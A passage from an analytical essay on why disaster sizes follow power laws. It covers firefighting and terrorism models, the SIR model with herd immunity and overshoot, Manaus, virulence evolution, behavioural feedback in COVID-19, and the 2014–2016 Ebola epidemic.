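A model of firefighting behaves much like these examples. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, Petrovic, Alderson and Carlson (2012) simulated fires spreading through 1,000 parcels of land, where each burning parcel could ignite others or burn out. When the two rates were equal and nobody fought the fire, fire sizes followed a power law with an alpha of 0.5, close to the value for recorded wildfires.

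Petrovic and colleagues then added to the model a crew that put out parcels at a fixed total rate. Such a crew becomes saturated as the fire spreads, because its effort per burning parcel shrinks. Stronger crews made the power law steeper, but the chance that the whole region burned remained substantial. Changing the conditions for spread so that parcels burned out faster than they ignited others gave the tail an exponential cut-off, which moved to smaller sizes as the fire's growth slowed.

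Petrovic and colleagues started fires with 20 burning parcels and varied how late the crew arrived. To keep the chance of losing the whole region constant, the crew's strength had to increase roughly exponentially with the delay. Past a certain delay, no crew made any difference, because the fire had already gone out or escaped control. With each 10% increase in the fire's growth rate, a crew of the same strength could contain only fires that were about a tenth as large when it arrived.

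The model leaves out geography, wind and regrowth, and its authors describe it as an intermediate step towards more detailed simulations. It is useful here because it produced thinning and truncation from explicit rules for spread and suppression, while the formulas above assume how h changes.

### Plots that grow while the state hunts for them

A terrorist attack usually does its damage within hours, so most of the time to respond is before the attack. Clauset and colleagues adapted Reed and Hughes's model to this situation by having the plan grow instead of the damage. They assumed that a plot's potential death toll increases exponentially with planning, because extra work adds more to an elaborate plan than to a crude one. Each step of planning also carries a small chance that the plotters give up or that the state catches them.

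Their notation is confusing, but the result is easy to derive again. Let the potential death toll start at m and grow at rate r. Let plotters carry out the attack at a constant rate s, and let plots fail at a constant rate f, whether through arrest or abandonment. The chance that a plot is still in preparation after time t is e^(−(s + f)t). Among the attacks that do take place, the share with more than t of planning behind them is also e^(−(s + f)t). To kill more than x people, plotters need to have planned for at least ln(x / m) ÷ r, so

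chance that an attack kills more than x = (m / x)^((s + f)/r).

In this model, alpha is (s + f)/r. Interruption prevents a share f/(s + f) of all plots and adds f/r to alpha, so the attacks that still happen are less often very large.

Clauset and colleagues printed the formula with the ratio inverted. As printed, it would make the tail heavier when the state interrupted more plots. The corrected version agrees better with their own explanation that states have a slight advantage over terrorists because they last longer. If plots end slightly faster than they grow, alpha is slightly above 1.

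In the model, the measured alpha of 1.38 for deaths means that each time the potential death toll doubles, about 62% of the remaining plots end, either in an attack or in failure. Planning for the 11 September attacks is thought to have begun in 1996. If five years of steady planning had raised the potential toll from 12 deaths, where the power law begins, to the 2,749 killed in New York, the toll would have doubled about every eight months, and plots would have lasted eight months on average. Only about one in 1,800 would have lasted five years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how a plot's potential toll changes over time.

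Attack data determine only the ratio between the rate at which plots end and the rate at which planning raises their potential death toll. Alpha is lower in the OECD than elsewhere, and in this model the reason could be that plots there end more slowly or that planning raises the potential death toll faster, perhaps because targets are more crowded. Death tolls can't show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for the police.

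Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unrealistic in several ways. Plotters usually decide the rough size of an attack before they start planning, and the growth must eventually stop. Their support for the link between planning and severity is a comparison of 11 September with the London bombings of 21 July 2005, a hurried copy of an attack two weeks earlier. None of the four main charges exploded on 21 July. Two examples chosen to fit the idea are weak evidence for an exponential relationship.

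They attributed the upper limit on severity to the choice of weapon, the choice of target or the resources available, not to the state. In their data, the worst knife attack killed or injured 107 people, the worst attack with firearms 1,058 and the worst with explosives 5,213. An earlier paper, Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, noted that attacks before 1998 might fit a power law with an exponential cut-off starting at 87 deaths. A rising stopping rate would produce this kind of cut-off, but Clauset and Young thought that technological limits might explain it. The 2001 attack on New York then killed more than 30 times as many people as the 87 at which the cut-off began.

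*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) presents a rival model in which interruption does not affect alpha. Terrorist cells merge at random and sometimes fall apart, and the severity of an attack is proportional to the size of the cell behind it. The model predicts an alpha of 1.5 whether cells break up because of internal quarrels or because of the police, and this is close to the measured 1.4 ± 0.2. It also assumes that new recruits immediately replace any terrorists the state removes, which rules out one of the main aims of counter-terrorism. Since both models fit the death tolls, the power law is not evidence that interruption shapes the tail.

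### Which assumptions matter most

The power law depends on exponential growth. Suppose instead that damage grew as the square of time, as a fire might if it spread outwards from a point at a steady speed. An event whose size after t days was (1 + t)² would take about 31 days to grow a thousandfold, roughly as long as one that doubled every three days. But it would take nearly three years to grow a millionfold, compared with 60 days for the doubling event. With h at 0.1 per day, its chance of growing that much would be practically zero instead of 0.25%. Real epidemics and worms slow down as they run short of targets, so the model probably overstates the far end of the tail for events that start small.

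Assuming that events are independent and alike causes an error in the opposite direction. If nine in ten events double in size every six days and the rest every day and a half, the fast ones make up about 91% of events that grow a thousandfold and 99.9% of those that grow a millionfold. An alpha estimated from ordinary events would mostly describe the slow ones. Something similar may happen with plotters. Clauset and colleagues cite an argument by Hoffman that counter-terrorism catches plotters who fail to learn from others' mistakes and leaves the most capable at large. The chance of stopping a plot would then fall the longer it survived, even if the police worked just as hard.

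Events that happen at the same time also have to share responders. When Petrovic and colleagues made two fires share one crew, it was sometimes best to abandon a fast-growing fire and save what was left of the other region. In the growth-and-stopping model, if four events double every six days and each faces the full stopping rate of 0.1 per day, there is about a 1% chance that at least one grows a thousandfold. If they split that rate equally, and a stopped event's share is not reassigned to the others, the chance is 64%.

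An attacker can launch several attacks at once to overload hospitals, or keep trying until one succeeds, whereas natural epidemics are not timed to cause overload. Even without overload, there is a 22% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts with the six-day doubling time grows a thousandfold, the same as for a single attempt with the day-and-a-half doubling time. For deliberate attacks, the number of attempts and whether they overlap can matter as much as how fast each one grows.

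If an epidemic or attack keeps growing past every size responders have dealt with before, its further course depends on how the stopping rate compares with the growth rate at that point. For each mechanism that might limit the worst events, the question is therefore whether the stopping rate rises, stays flat or falls as damage grows.

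## Epidemics that run out of people to infect

An epidemic eventually slows down even if nobody responds to it, because people who have died or become immune can't catch the disease again. This raises the stopping rate as damage grows, but only late in the epidemic. If a disease has an R0 of 3 and 80 million people have caught it, about 99% of humanity is still susceptible, and each case infects 2.97 other people on average.

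### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

Epidemiologists usually describe this process with a simplified form of a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides the population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people (including the dead), who can do neither. In the model, everyone mixes at random, so the number of new infections each day is proportional to the number of infected people and to the share of the population that is still susceptible. A fixed fraction of infected people recover or die each day.

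In this model, Rt equals R0 times the susceptible share. Rt falls to 1 once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease. This share, the herd immunity threshold, is two thirds when R0 is 3.

The epidemic continues past the threshold because the number of infected people peaks as the population crosses it. With an R0 of 3, 30% of the population is infected at that moment. Each of them will infect less than one other person on average, but together they infect many people. Epidemiologists call these later infections the overshoot.

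The total share infected, z, follows from a short argument. Each infected person makes R0 contacts that would pass on the disease to a susceptible person. If a share z of the population gets infected, the average person is therefore on the receiving end of R0 × z such contacts. If the contacts are random, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−R0 z). The share that escapes is also 1 − z, so

z = 1 − e^(−R0 z).

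This is the final-size equation. The overshoot is z minus the herd immunity threshold.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Total infected | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19% |

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that the overshoot can't exceed 29.8% of the population. It reaches this maximum at an R0 of about 2.15, when five out of six people get infected. If R0 is much higher, most people catch the disease before the epidemic peaks, so fewer are left to infect afterwards.

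### Uneven contact

The threshold of 1 − 1/R0 assumes that immunity is spread evenly, as it would be if people were vaccinated at random. But in an epidemic, people with many contacts tend to be infected early. They also tend to infect the most others, so their immunity slows the epidemic more than an average person's does.

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*, estimated the size of this effect. They divided a population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey, and gave a quarter of each group half the normal number of contacts and another quarter twice the normal number. They then calculated the smallest first wave that would prevent a second one after all restrictions ended. With an R0 of 2.5, it infected 43% of the population instead of 60%. Differences in activity caused most of the reduction,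 since age alone lowered the threshold only to 56%. In the 43% wave, 78% of the most active teenagers caught the disease, but only 15% of the least active people over 60.

Britton and colleagues say that their result is an illustration and that the activity levels are arbitrary. The threshold also depends on how an epidemic ends. When they simulated severe restrictions that were all lifted at the end of June, a second wave followed, and more people caught the disease in total than under moderate restrictions.

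People also differ in how easily they catch a disease from the same contact. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, derived formulas for the threshold in this case. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve, and CV is its standard deviation divided by its mean, then

threshold = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²)).

For an R0 of 2.5, the herd immunity threshold is 60% if everyone is alike, 37% if the CV of susceptibility is 1 and 17% if it is 2. If people differ in their number of contacts instead of their susceptibility, 2CV² replaces CV² in the formula, and a CV of 2 gives a threshold of 10%. These differences also reduce the total number of infections. At an R0 of 3, the share infected falls from 94% to 67% when the CV of susceptibility is 1, and to 33% when it is 2.

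The answer depends heavily on a quantity that is almost impossible to measure, according to Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*. Some researchers chose high values during the COVID-19 pandemic. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an article opposed to lockdowns, cited models that put the herd-immunity threshold at 10% to 20%. *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (2023) describes an effect in the opposite direction. People catch diseases from their neighbours and friends, so immunity clusters in some parts of the network and leaves others exposed. In some networks, this can make immunity from infection less effective than random vaccination.

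### Manaus

Manaus, a Brazilian city of 2.2 million people, is a test of these predictions because restrictions did little to slow its first wave of COVID-19. For *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020) tested monthly samples from blood donors for antibodies. The share with antibodies rose from less than 1% in March 2020 to 52.5% in June, then fell as antibodies faded. After correcting for this fading, Buss and colleagues estimated that 66% of the population had caught the virus by July and 76% by October. The simple model predicts 89% to 94% for an R0 between 2.5 and 3.

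The shortfall might come from uneven contact or from people keeping their distance. New infections began to decline in late April, when somewhere between 5% and 46% of the population had caught the virus. That range includes Britton and colleagues' 43% but is too wide to confirm it. The city had also introduced restrictions in March.

The simple model matches the overshoot in Manaus only because it overestimates both the share of people infected by the peak and the final total by about 20 percentage points. It puts them at 57% and 86%, while Nguyen and colleagues' figures for the city were about 36% and 66%. They thought the model fitted well because it predicted an overshoot of 29% and they measured 30%. The estimates for the city also depend on the correction for fading antibodies, which Buss and colleagues chose so that there would be few new infections in July and August.

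Then a second wave began in late 2020 and killed more people than the first. Manaus had recorded 3,789 deaths from severe respiratory illness by 1 October, including 2,642 confirmed COVID-19 deaths. By 2 April 2021, the reported COVID-19 death toll was 8,432, or 386 per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *Effectiveness of CoronaVac among healthcare workers*.

One explanation is that Buss and colleagues' estimate was too high. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*, argued that if each wave had infected 76% of the population, at least 52% would have caught the virus twice, far more than studies of repeat blood donors suggested. In their model, the waves infected 30% and 40%, and the city was still below the herd immunity threshold after the first. But they switched R0 between 2.5 and 0.8 by hand to produce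 the two waves, so the model's fit is weak evidence for these numbers. *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* also estimates a slower build-up of infections, with 77.1% infected only by May 2021.

The original group defended its estimate in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology* (Prete, Buss and colleagues, 2022). Using a better correction for fading antibodies, the group again found that 75% of the city had caught the virus by December 2020. However, the new correction does not solve the problem that blood donors are not a random sample of the population.

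The other explanation is the Gamma variant, which emerged in November 2020 and could partly evade immunity. In *Reinfection by the SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant in blood donors in Manaus, Brazil*, Prete and colleagues followed 238 people who had given blood in both waves. Under their strictest definition of reinfection, 13.6% of Gamma infections were reinfections, and an earlier infection reduced the risk of catching Gamma by 85%. Under the loosest, 39.3% were reinfections and the reduction in risk was 40%.

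Gamma would have spread much faster if past infection gave 40% protection rather than 85%. Suppose 75% of the city had caught the virus, Gamma had an R0 of 3, and reinfected people were as contagious as anyone else. With 85% protection, Rt would have been about 1.1 when Gamma arrived, enough for a small second wave. With 40% protection, it would have been 2.1, as if only 30% of the city were immune. Researchers still can't say how much of the second wave each explanation accounts for.

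### Outbreaks near the threshold

The final-size equation describes large epidemics, but many outbreaks never become large. When R0 is below 1, an outbreak infects 1/(1 − R0) people on average, or ten people if R0 is 0.9. When R0 is above 1, an outbreak that starts from a single case can still die out early. *Solution of an infection model near threshold* gives the chance of a large epidemic as 1 − 1/R0, so at an R0 of 1.5 two out of three introductions die out, which makes large epidemics rarer but not smaller.

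If R0 is exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow the power law with an alpha of 0.5 that Corral used for epidemics held in balance by society's response. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky showed in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* that in a population of N people, this power law ends at about N^(2/3) infections, and larger outbreaks are practically impossible. Once an outbreak has infected n people, the susceptible share has shrunk by n/N and Rt has dropped just below 1. Outbreaks with that Rt infect about N/n people on average. The power law, which assumes no shortage of susceptible people, has a mean of about the square root of n if it is cut off at n. The two means are equal when n is about N^(2/3).

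For a world population of 8 billion, N^(2/3) is 4 million, or 0.05% of humanity. A balanced epidemic would therefore end long before it ran out of people to infect, which is a real case of truncation. The scaling law leaves out constant factors, so 4 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The result holds only if R0 is within about N^(−1/3) of 1, which for the world population means between 0.9995 and 1.0005. At an R0 of 1.01, the final-size equation gives about 160 million infections, or 2% of the population. The cut-off also requires contact rates to stay constant for the whole outbreak. An outbreak that reached 4 million infections this way would last on the order of 2,000 infectious periods, or about 27 years if each period lasted five days. If people relaxed whenever cases fell, as they often do, Rt would return to 1 and infections would continue past the cut-off.

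Data from islands also fail to match the simple theory. *Power laws governing epidemics in isolated populations* (Rhodes and Anderson, 1996) studied measles on small islands, where the virus kept dying out and then arriving again from outside. Both the size and the duration of outbreaks followed power laws, and the Faroe Islands had the very heavy tail mentioned earlier, with an alpha of about 0.25. At that value, an outbreak has an 18% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance of infecting more than 10,000, compared with 3% and 1% at an alpha of 0.5. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's cut-off for a population of 25,000 would be below 1,000 infections.

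Rhodes and Anderson reproduced the exponents with a model in which people on a grid infect their neighbours. The islands' history of immunity probably matters too, because few people are susceptible soon after a large epidemic, but a whole generation is susceptible many years later. Either way, running out of people to infect did little to thin the tail below the largest outbreaks, and it limited those mainly because the islands were small.

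### What the limit caps

The final-size equation limits how many people one wave can infect, but the number of deaths also depends on the infection fatality rate. In a world of 8 billion where nobody responds, a new disease with an R0 of 3 that kills 30% of the people it infects would infect 94% of the population, or 7.5 billion people, and kill about 2.3 billion. That R0 and fatality rate are plausible, since smallpox killed roughly 30% of its victims and had an estimated R0 between 3.5 and 6.

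Lowering R0 from 3 to 1.5 would still leave 1.4 billion deaths. At an R0 of 3, differences in susceptibility with a CV of 1 would reduce the toll to 1.6 billion, and a CV of 2 would reduce it to about 800 million. All of these tolls would still be several times that of the Black Death. If the power law from earlier, with an alpha of 0.71 and a minimum of 10,000 deaths, stopped at 2.3 billion deaths instead of 8 billion, the average toll per epidemic would fall from about 1.24 million to about 850,000.

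The fatality rate may also rise during an epidemic. Prete and colleagues estimated that the overall infection fatality rate in Manaus rose at least 2.9-fold as the city's health system collapsed. Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, found about 4.1 times as many suspected COVID-19 hospitalizations per infection at the peak of the second wave as in the first. The Gamma variant may have caused more severe illness, which would explain part of both increases.

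The cap also doesn't apply to later waves if immunity fades or a variant evades it, because the final-size equation assumes that protection from both infection and death is complete and permanent. In the hypothetical, 5.7 billion people would survive the first wave. If a variant with the same R0 and fatality rate escaped their immunity completely, it would kill another 1.6 billion, bringing the total to 3.9 billion. Complete escape within a few years would be unusual, and immunity often keeps protecting people from death after it has stopped protecting them from infection.

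Isolated populations escape an epidemic as long as the pathogen doesn't reach them, so they may matter more than anything else for the survival of the species. But when isolation fails, they are often worse off than other populations, because few of their members are immune. In 1846, measles reached the Faroe Islands for the first time in 65 years and infected about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants. The Danish physician Peter Panum noticed that old people who had caught it in 1781 were still immune. When measles arrived in Fiji in 1875, it killed an estimated 40,000 people, about a quarter of the population. Whole villages were ill at once and there was often nobody to bring food and water, so the disease was far more deadly than in places where most adults had already had it.

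### Do the deadliest pathogens burn themselves out?

People often argue that a very lethal pathogen can't cause a very large epidemic because it kills its hosts before they can infect others. This is true under certain conditions. Suppose that people infected with a harmless version of a pathogen recover at a constant rate and are contagious for ten days on average. A lethal version adds a constant death rate, so some patients die before they would have recovered. If 30% of patients die, the average contagious period falls to seven days, and if 90% die, it falls to one day. If the harmless version had an R0 of 6, the version that kills 90% would have an R0 of 0.6, and its outbreaks would die out.

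If a lethal disease has a measured R0 of 3, however, that figure already includes this reduction, so it is a mistake to count the disease's lethality as further protection. The reduction also disappears if people die after they have stopped being contagious, or if they infect others mostly before they become seriously ill. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but only after years in which they can pass it on. The bodies of Ebola victims can infect mourners at funerals. Mosquitoes and contaminated water can spread a disease from patients too sick to leave their beds. If a pathogen lives mainly in animals, as the plague bacterium does, killing humans does little to slow its spread.

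A related argument is that pathogens evolve to become milder. Around 1980, the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May developed the theory of virulence trade-offs, which explains when this should happen. A strain that multiplies faster inside its host is more contagious per day but kills sooner. In a disease that circulates permanently, the strain with the highest R0 outcompetes the others, and its lethality may be low, moderate or high depending on how the two effects balance.

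The best-known test of the theory began in 1950, when the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus, which mosquitoes carry from rabbit to rabbit, to control the country's rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits, usually within two weeks. By rough estimates, the population dropped from 600 million to 100 million in about two years. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected strains from the wild and measured how deadly they were in laboratory rabbits. Within a few years, the most common strains were ones that killed 70% to 95% of infected rabbits. These strains spread better than the original because rabbits lived longer with the skin lesions from which mosquitoes pick up the virus. Much milder strains spread less well because rabbits recovered from them quickly.

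The virus became milder, as the argument predicts, but a disease that kills 70% of its victims would still be a catastrophe for humans. Most of the decline in rabbits came early. The rabbits also evolved. After about seven yearly epidemics, a strain that used to kill about 90% of wild rabbits killed only about a quarter of them. Seven human generations take closer to two centuries. Later, some strains of the virus became highly lethal again as the rabbits grew more resistant.

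Evolution towards mildness would also have little time to act in a fast pandemic. The prediction that the strain with the highest R0 wins applies to a disease in long-term balance with its hosts. While most people are still susceptible, selection favours the strain that spreads fastest, even if it kills sooner. In the hypothetical pandemic with an R0 of 3, most infections would happen during that phase or soon after it.

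## How people change their behaviour during epidemics

An epidemic that ends because too few people are left to infect has usually infected a large share of the population. People can slow an epidemic much earlier by avoiding each other, and many start to do so before anyone orders them to. If they become more careful as deaths mount, the response strengthens as the damage grows, which is necessary for a thinner tail.

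### From deaths to contact and back

The simplest way to model this is to let transmission fall as recent deaths rise. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, did so by adding one term to a standard epidemic model:

new infections per day = β × S × I / [1 + (δ/δc)^k].

Here β is the transmission rate, S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, and δ is the current daily death rate. The constant δc is the death rate at which people have cut transmission in half, and k describes how abruptly they react as deaths approach that level. It follows that

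Rt = R0 × S / [1 + (δ/δc)^k].

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, S is close to 1, and Rt reaches 1 when the expression in square brackets equals R0. That happens when

daily death rate = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k).

If deaths rise above this level, people see less of each other, Rt drops below 1 and deaths fall. If deaths drop below it, people relax and Rt climbs back above 1. The epidemic therefore settles on a plateau, with most of the population still susceptible. This feedback gives a reason for the balance that Corral assumed in explaining the heavy tail. In a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3 and δc at 50 deaths a day, the plateau is 100 deaths a day if k is 1, 71 if k is 2 and 59 if k is 4. If people ignored the deaths, a disease with an infection fatality rate of 1% would kill more than 3,000 a day at its peak.

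Repeated waves come from the delay between infection and death. People react to deaths from infections that happened weeks ago, so infections overshoot the plateau before anyone takes precautions. Deaths then stay high for weeks after infections start to fall, so people remain cautious for longer than they need to. Once deaths drop, people relax and the cycle starts again. Weitz and colleagues simulated delays of 7 to 28 days between hospital admission and death, and longer delays produced larger swings. If people in the model instead respond to the total number of deaths so far, which never falls, the epidemic declines quickly after its peak.

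### Daily deaths have a ceiling, but total deaths keep growing

The formula for the plateau does not include the infection fatality rate. If a disease is thirty times as lethal, people hold the epidemic at the same number of daily deaths, with a thirtieth of the infections. The table applies the formula to a population of 10 million, with R0 at 3, k at 2 and δc at 50 deaths a day. These calculations go beyond those of Weitz and colleagues, and they assume that people react instantly and never tire of taking precautions.

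| Infection fatality rate | Deaths with no response | With response, vaccine after one year | With response, no vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94,000 | 23,000 | 67,000 |
| 10% | 940,000 | 26,000 | 670,000 |
| 30% | 2.8 million | 26,000 | 2.0 million |

Without a vaccine, infections continue until the population reaches herd immunity, so changes in behaviour prevent only the deaths from infections beyond that point. Reaching herd immunity takes about five years for the mildest of the three diseases and about 155 years for the most lethal, by which time births would have replaced the whole population. If a vaccine arrives after one year, changes in behaviour cut deaths about fourfold for the mildest disease and more than a hundredfold for the most lethal. Avoiding infection therefore protects people mainly by delaying infections until something else, such as a vaccine, can prevent them.

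Ordinary caution plus a vaccine could truncate the tail of epidemic death tolls. On the plateau, deaths grow by the same amount every day, not exponentially. If P people die each day and a vaccine or cure has a constant chance h of arriving each day, the chance that the epidemic kills more than x people is e^(−hx/P), which falls much faster than any power law. For 8 billion people, the plateau in the table is about 57,000 deaths a day. If a vaccine takes a year on average, the mean toll is about 21 million, and the chance of more than 100 million deaths is 0.8%.

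The calculation assumes that δc is similar in every epidemic, which nobody has shown. The United States recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, or between 3 and 4 per million people per day from mid-March, so the assumed value of 5 per million is the right order of magnitude for that country and disease. If people elsewhere, or in a later epidemic, were willing or forced to tolerate ten times as many deaths, the ceiling would be ten times higher.

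The other weak point is delay. If infections double every three days and deaths follow three weeks after infection, infections grow about 128-fold in those three weeks. A population of 10 million that began to react at 50 deaths a day would face roughly 6,400 a day three weeks later, whatever it did. If infections doubled every day and a half, the factor would be about 16,000, and the epidemic would have infected almost everyone before the reaction began. People can shorten the delay by reacting to case counts or to deaths in other countries, as many did in early 2020 when they saw reports from Italy.

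### Evidence from COVID-19

Growth rates in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic looked much like those in the feedback model. In *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) compared daily deaths across countries and US states. Growth started at widely different rates, but in every place it fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days of the 25th death and then hovered around zero or below. In epidemiological models, this implies that Rt stayed near 1 almost everywhere after the first month. They argued that because this pattern appeared under very different policies, researchers who ignore it may give government orders too much credit.

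However, this pattern could reflect private caution, government orders or both, because governments also react to deaths. Arithmetic also partly explains why growth is near zero. Daily deaths that rose by 5% a day for 200 days would multiply about 17,000-fold, so no long epidemic can sustain that rate, whatever causes it to slow. Growth can also be zero at any number of deaths, so it doesn't show whether a better response would have halved them.

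The 2020 version of Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha's paper reported that differences in growth between places fell quickly and then remained relatively low. In the version published in the *International Economic Review* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2024), the differences "remained high afterward" and growth rates "fluctuated substantially around 0%". The published results still fit a pull towards an Rt of 1, especially a delayed one, but they weaken the claim that the epidemic behaved the same way everywhere.

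Visits to American businesses provide better evidence on what caused the drop in contact. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Goolsbee and Syverson used phone-location records to count visits to about 2.25 million businesses. They compared similar businesses within the same commuting area, some under a shelter-in-place order and some not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began falling before the orders, fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and shifted from busy shops to quieter ones. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists work, activity fell by 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by 5% when they lifted them.

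Foot traffic is a poor measure of infection risk in factories, offices and homes, and Goolsbee and Syverson acknowledge that it does not capture manufacturing activity. Comparing neighbouring counties can also understate the effect of a stay-at-home order, because people across the border hear about it and may take it as a sign of danger and stay at home too. Syverson adds that voluntary caution does not make lockdowns useless. People have little reason to consider the risk they pose to strangers, so they tend to take less care than would be best for everyone.

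Weitz and colleagues tested their model against deaths and phone-based mobility data from 17 US states up to June 2020. The model predicts that people will move around more only once deaths have peaked, but in most states mobility began to rise while deaths were still increasing. Only New York and Washington came close to the prediction. Weitz and colleagues could reproduce the observed pattern by adding fatigue, so that people gradually return to normal life as total deaths accumulate. If nothing else changed in the model, fatigue led to roughly the same epidemic as no caution at all, and herd immunity ended it. If people kept wearing masks and made each contact safer, the epidemic had a single peak. They present the fatigue model as a proof of concept, and other explanations would fit the same curves.

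In *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics* (2021), the economist Andrew Atkeson used a similar feedback model to estimate how behaviour affected deaths in the United States. Behaviour turned a short, very sharp epidemic into a long one, and extra distancing without a vaccine brought rapidly diminishing returns over the long run. However, early measures combined with fast vaccine development could have saved nearly 300,000 more lives than the actual course was then expected to save. In a 2024 follow-up, Atkeson and the epidemiologist Stephen Kissler estimated that caution and vaccines together had saved roughly 800,000 American lives. Behaviour alone would only have postponed infections, and vaccines alone would have come after most people had caught the virus. These figures depend on a model of what people would have done otherwise, and a population that never reacts to mass death is an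 unrealistic baseline. They also count everything that reduced contact as behaviour, including government orders.

Sweden is the usual test of voluntary distancing, because in the spring of 2020 it kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open while its neighbours closed theirs. Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) compared bank customers in Sweden and Denmark and found that spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and about 29% in Denmark, which agrees well with the American results on shops. Deaths differed far more than spending. By the end of 2020, Sweden had recorded about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway and four times as many as Denmark. Graphs in *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks* show a clear downturn after the first wave in most European countries, but a plateau with only a partial downturn in Sweden.

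Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) compared Sweden with a composite of similar countries that had locked down. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut Sweden's deaths in the first half of 2020 by 38%, even though Swedes had reduced their movements substantially on their own. The comparison can't remove every other difference between the countries, such as how many infected travellers arrived early or how well care homes protected their residents. Sweden also imposed some rules, including a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The gap in deaths between Sweden and its neighbours narrowed later, and some estimates of excess deaths for 2020 to 2022 put Sweden level with them or lower. Norway had most of its COVID-19 deaths after vaccination, when each infection was much less dangerous. Voluntary caution seems to have been enough to stop exponential growth in Sweden, but at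 a higher level of daily deaths than in countries that added lockdown orders.

### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 shows how people respond to a disease much more lethal than COVID-19, which kills about one in a hundred of the people it infects, or fewer. The epidemic began in southern Guinea in December 2013, and health authorities identified it in March 2014, when it was already reaching Liberia. No earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded 425 cases, but this one spread to the capitals of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Early estimates of R0 were between about 1.7 and 2. People with Ebola are not contagious until they have symptoms, but they become very contagious as they get sicker and remain so after death.

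In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection of Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. They extrapolated from case counts up to late August, when cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Without more interventions or changes in behaviour, they expected 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. They also calculated that cases would fall and the epidemic would end if burials were safe and about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Each month of delay in reaching this level would roughly triple peak daily cases.

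By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, about 3% of the number projected. New cases in Liberia had peaked in September, at about the time the projection appeared. Over the whole epidemic, the three countries recorded about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths.

Defenders of the projection point out that it described what would happen if nothing changed, and that it helped to persuade governments to send money and troops. On this view, its failure measures the success of the response. Several estimates credit particular measures:

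- For Liberia between 23 September and 31 October 2014, Washington and Meltzer at the CDC estimated that treatment units alone prevented about 2,200 cases, safer care in the community alone about 4,500, and the two together about 9,100.
- For Sierra Leone, Kucharski and colleagues (2015) estimated that extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015, four times as many as the country recorded in the whole epidemic.
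- For safe burials by Red Cross teams in the three countries, Tiffany and colleagues (2017) estimated between 1,400 and 10,500 prevented cases.

These numbers can't be added together, because each comes from its own assumption about what would have happened otherwise. The Liberian estimate is also somewhat circular, because it uses the same model that overestimated the epidemic.

Most of the foreign treatment units in Liberia opened after Ebola cases had begun to fall, which is evidence against their beds having caused the decline. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 units built by the US military had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine had treated none. The anthropologist Paul Richards argued in *Ebola: How a People's Science Helped End an Epidemic* (2016) that villagers had worked out how the disease spread and changed how they cared for the sick and buried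 the dead, often before outside help arrived.

A study of Lofa County, where the Liberian epidemic started, suggests the two explanations are hard to separate. Funk and colleagues (2017) estimated that the share of patients who sought care roughly doubled during the outbreak there, and that isolation led these patients to infect 62% fewer people. Transmission began to decline in early August, as the local treatment centre expanded. More beds would have achieved little if families had kept hiding their sick relatives, but families who wanted to avoid infection also needed somewhere to send them.

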